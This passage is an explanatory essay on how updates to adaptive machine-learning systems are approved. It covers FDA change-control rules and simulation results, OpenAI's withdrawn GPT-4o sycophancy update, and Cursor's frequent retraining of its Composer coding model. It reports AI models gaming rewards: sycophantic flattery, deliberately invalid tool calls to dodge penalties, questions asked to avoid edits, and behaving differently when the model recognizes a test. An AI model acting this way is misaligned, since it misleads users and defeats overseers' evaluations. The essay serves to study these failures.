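Comparing only with the latest version lost about seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the original prevented this, but in the second simulation it let the device lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be much worse than its predecessor and still pass. The two rules with error budgets did well in all three simulations, but they delayed updates. In the third simulation, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5% with an error budget and 92.2% with every update approved. Never updating was safest when the proposed updates were bad, but by far the worst choice when they were good.

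The FDA's guidance combines the second and third rules, since manufacturers compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. This prevents a device from falling far below the original, but the device may still lose later improvements. If early updates raise sensitivity from 87% to 92%, ten later updates that each lower it by half a point can bring it back to 87% without failing either comparison. A manufacturer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with the best one so far.

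Section 515C protects against a similar decline from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under that plan. But once the FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, other manufacturers can use that version for comparison.

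Error budgets also failed in one of the simulations. Conditions changed so much that the better of two models kept changing, and bad updates were approved because they looked good at certain times. The rule with an error budget ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using such a rule. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents approval rules for changing conditions.

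The group also doubts that any automatic rule can run indefinitely, because controlling errors forever would slow the approval of good updates too much. It suggests a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic rule for the updates in between.

### An update that passed its tests

Developers of language models usually decide for themselves when an update is ready. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this decision went wrong with the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered ChatGPT users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

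OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year. For each one, its engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into a single model and evaluated it. The April update did well on most of the standard tests, which covered mathematics, programming, general conversation and personality. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model while others kept the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

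OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with poor answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please people at the expense of honesty. Staff had discussed the risk, and researchers at the company were working on related problems. Some experts who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively.

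The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this fault because it took into account users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on those same ratings. A model that learns to flatter people can do well on both. Testing with more users would have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model, but would not have shown whether its answers were good for them.

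OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because changes can interact in this way, the FDA asks manufacturers to assess the cumulative effect of their changes as well as each one separately.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days could expose a great many people to a bad update.

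OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release, even if the only evidence was expert judgement. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and fuller announcements of what each update changes.

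The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts' doubts. Giving experts more power to stop a release would probably have helped. But a vague feeling that something is off is hard to use as a pass mark, and experts who act on one will sometimes stop a good update. The new sycophancy tests are easier to apply consistently, though they cover only a fault OpenAI now knows about.

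### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code, much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, published by Cursor on 26 March 2026) describes how the company retrains the model.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor's software turns users' responses, such as whether they keep the model's edits, into rewards, and reinforcement learning uses these rewards to adjust all the model's parameters. The company then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

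This method is periodic retraining, since each version stays fixed while people use it, but new versions replace old ones so often that the system comes close to learning continuously. The method produced modest gains in an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

It also taught the model two ways to avoid bad rewards. Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid penalties by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model learned to ask users questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply if the team hadn't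 noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a greater risk when a model learns from live use, but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas a real programmer who wants working code will be dissatisfied. This check works for faults that users notice quickly, but a programmer may keep an edit that contains a security flaw, and the reward will then reinforce the mistake. GPT-4o's users also approved of responses that were bad for them.

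A model may also pass tests before release without behaving the same way for users. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that the company's model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and behaves differently in the simulated one.

### What a test can establish in five hours

Frequent updates don't by themselves prevent thorough testing. A company with enough computers can run thousands of programming tasks in parallel and score them automatically within an hour. A clean run on 3,000 randomly chosen tasks is equally good evidence about a version regardless of how long it will stay in use.

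A version is hard to evaluate when outcomes take longer to appear than the version lasts. Cursor usually gets a user's response within an hour, but a security flaw may go unnoticed for months. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer has to wait up to 30 months to learn whether a patient had the disease. If that developer released a new version every five hours, it would release about 4,400 versions before it could fully score the first.

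By the time a version of the model has built up a good record in service, an update has replaced it. The record is evidence about the new version only if the two versions rarely behave differently.

Frequent releases also make the statistical trap worse. A company that releases a version every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. If each version lost a hundredth of a percentage point on some measure, the loss after a year would be 17.5 points. Measuring one version's error rate that precisely takes about 184 million cases, so the company has to keep much older versions and regularly test the newest against them.

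A short test is therefore best at catching large, sudden faults on tasks that the company already knows how to score. The company has to catch slow declines and unfamiliar faults through monitoring, and it needs a way to restore an earlier version quickly. Relying on these measures may be acceptable for a programming tool whose users can review and undo its edits, but it is much less acceptable for an intensive care monitor, because restoring the old version won't help a patient whose emergency the new one missed.

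### Too narrow or too permissive

Some critics think that change control plans allow too little. In the FDA's January 2025 webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff reported that commenters on the draft had asked for more kinds of change. The agency added some, but *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the final version allows nearly the same kinds as the draft. A manufacturer has to foresee each change, describe it precisely and state how it will test it. This is hardest when conditions change unexpectedly, which is also when adaptation is most useful.

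This could be restrictive. Both of Cursor's remedies changed how the company calculated rewards, which is part of the retraining method, so under an FDA plan each would probably count as a change to the protocol and require a new application. However, plans are optional, and a manufacturer that can't predict a change loses nothing by having one, because it would have to apply for that change even without a plan.

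A plan can also specify that the device will retrain whenever its data drift beyond a stated limit, without the manufacturer having to predict the cause. But the manufacturer can't decide on its own to change the device's purpose. In the FDA's examples, this restriction prevents a tool for doctors from becoming one for patients without a review of the new risks.

Other critics think regulators give up too much control. Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the FDA's original proposal contained no specific rules for approving updates, even though such rules would be its main protection against bad updates. They added that manufacturers sometimes change products for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to draw comparisons. The later guidance partly answers this criticism by requiring comparisons with both the original and the latest version, but it leaves manufacturers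 to propose their own margins and statistical tests.

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and less on planned changes to the algorithm, because even a model that never changes can become unsafe when its patient population changes. The FDA does expect manufacturers to monitor updated devices, and it asks whether they have a plan for restoring earlier versions.

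In the simulations, refusing all updates did badly under some conditions, and so did comparing each update only with the previous one, which supports both groups of critics. Wider plans are therefore easiest to justify where correct answers arrive quickly and manufacturers can test each version against all earlier ones. They are hardest to justify for devices like the cancer blood test, where a bad update could stay in use for years before anyone had the labels to detect it.
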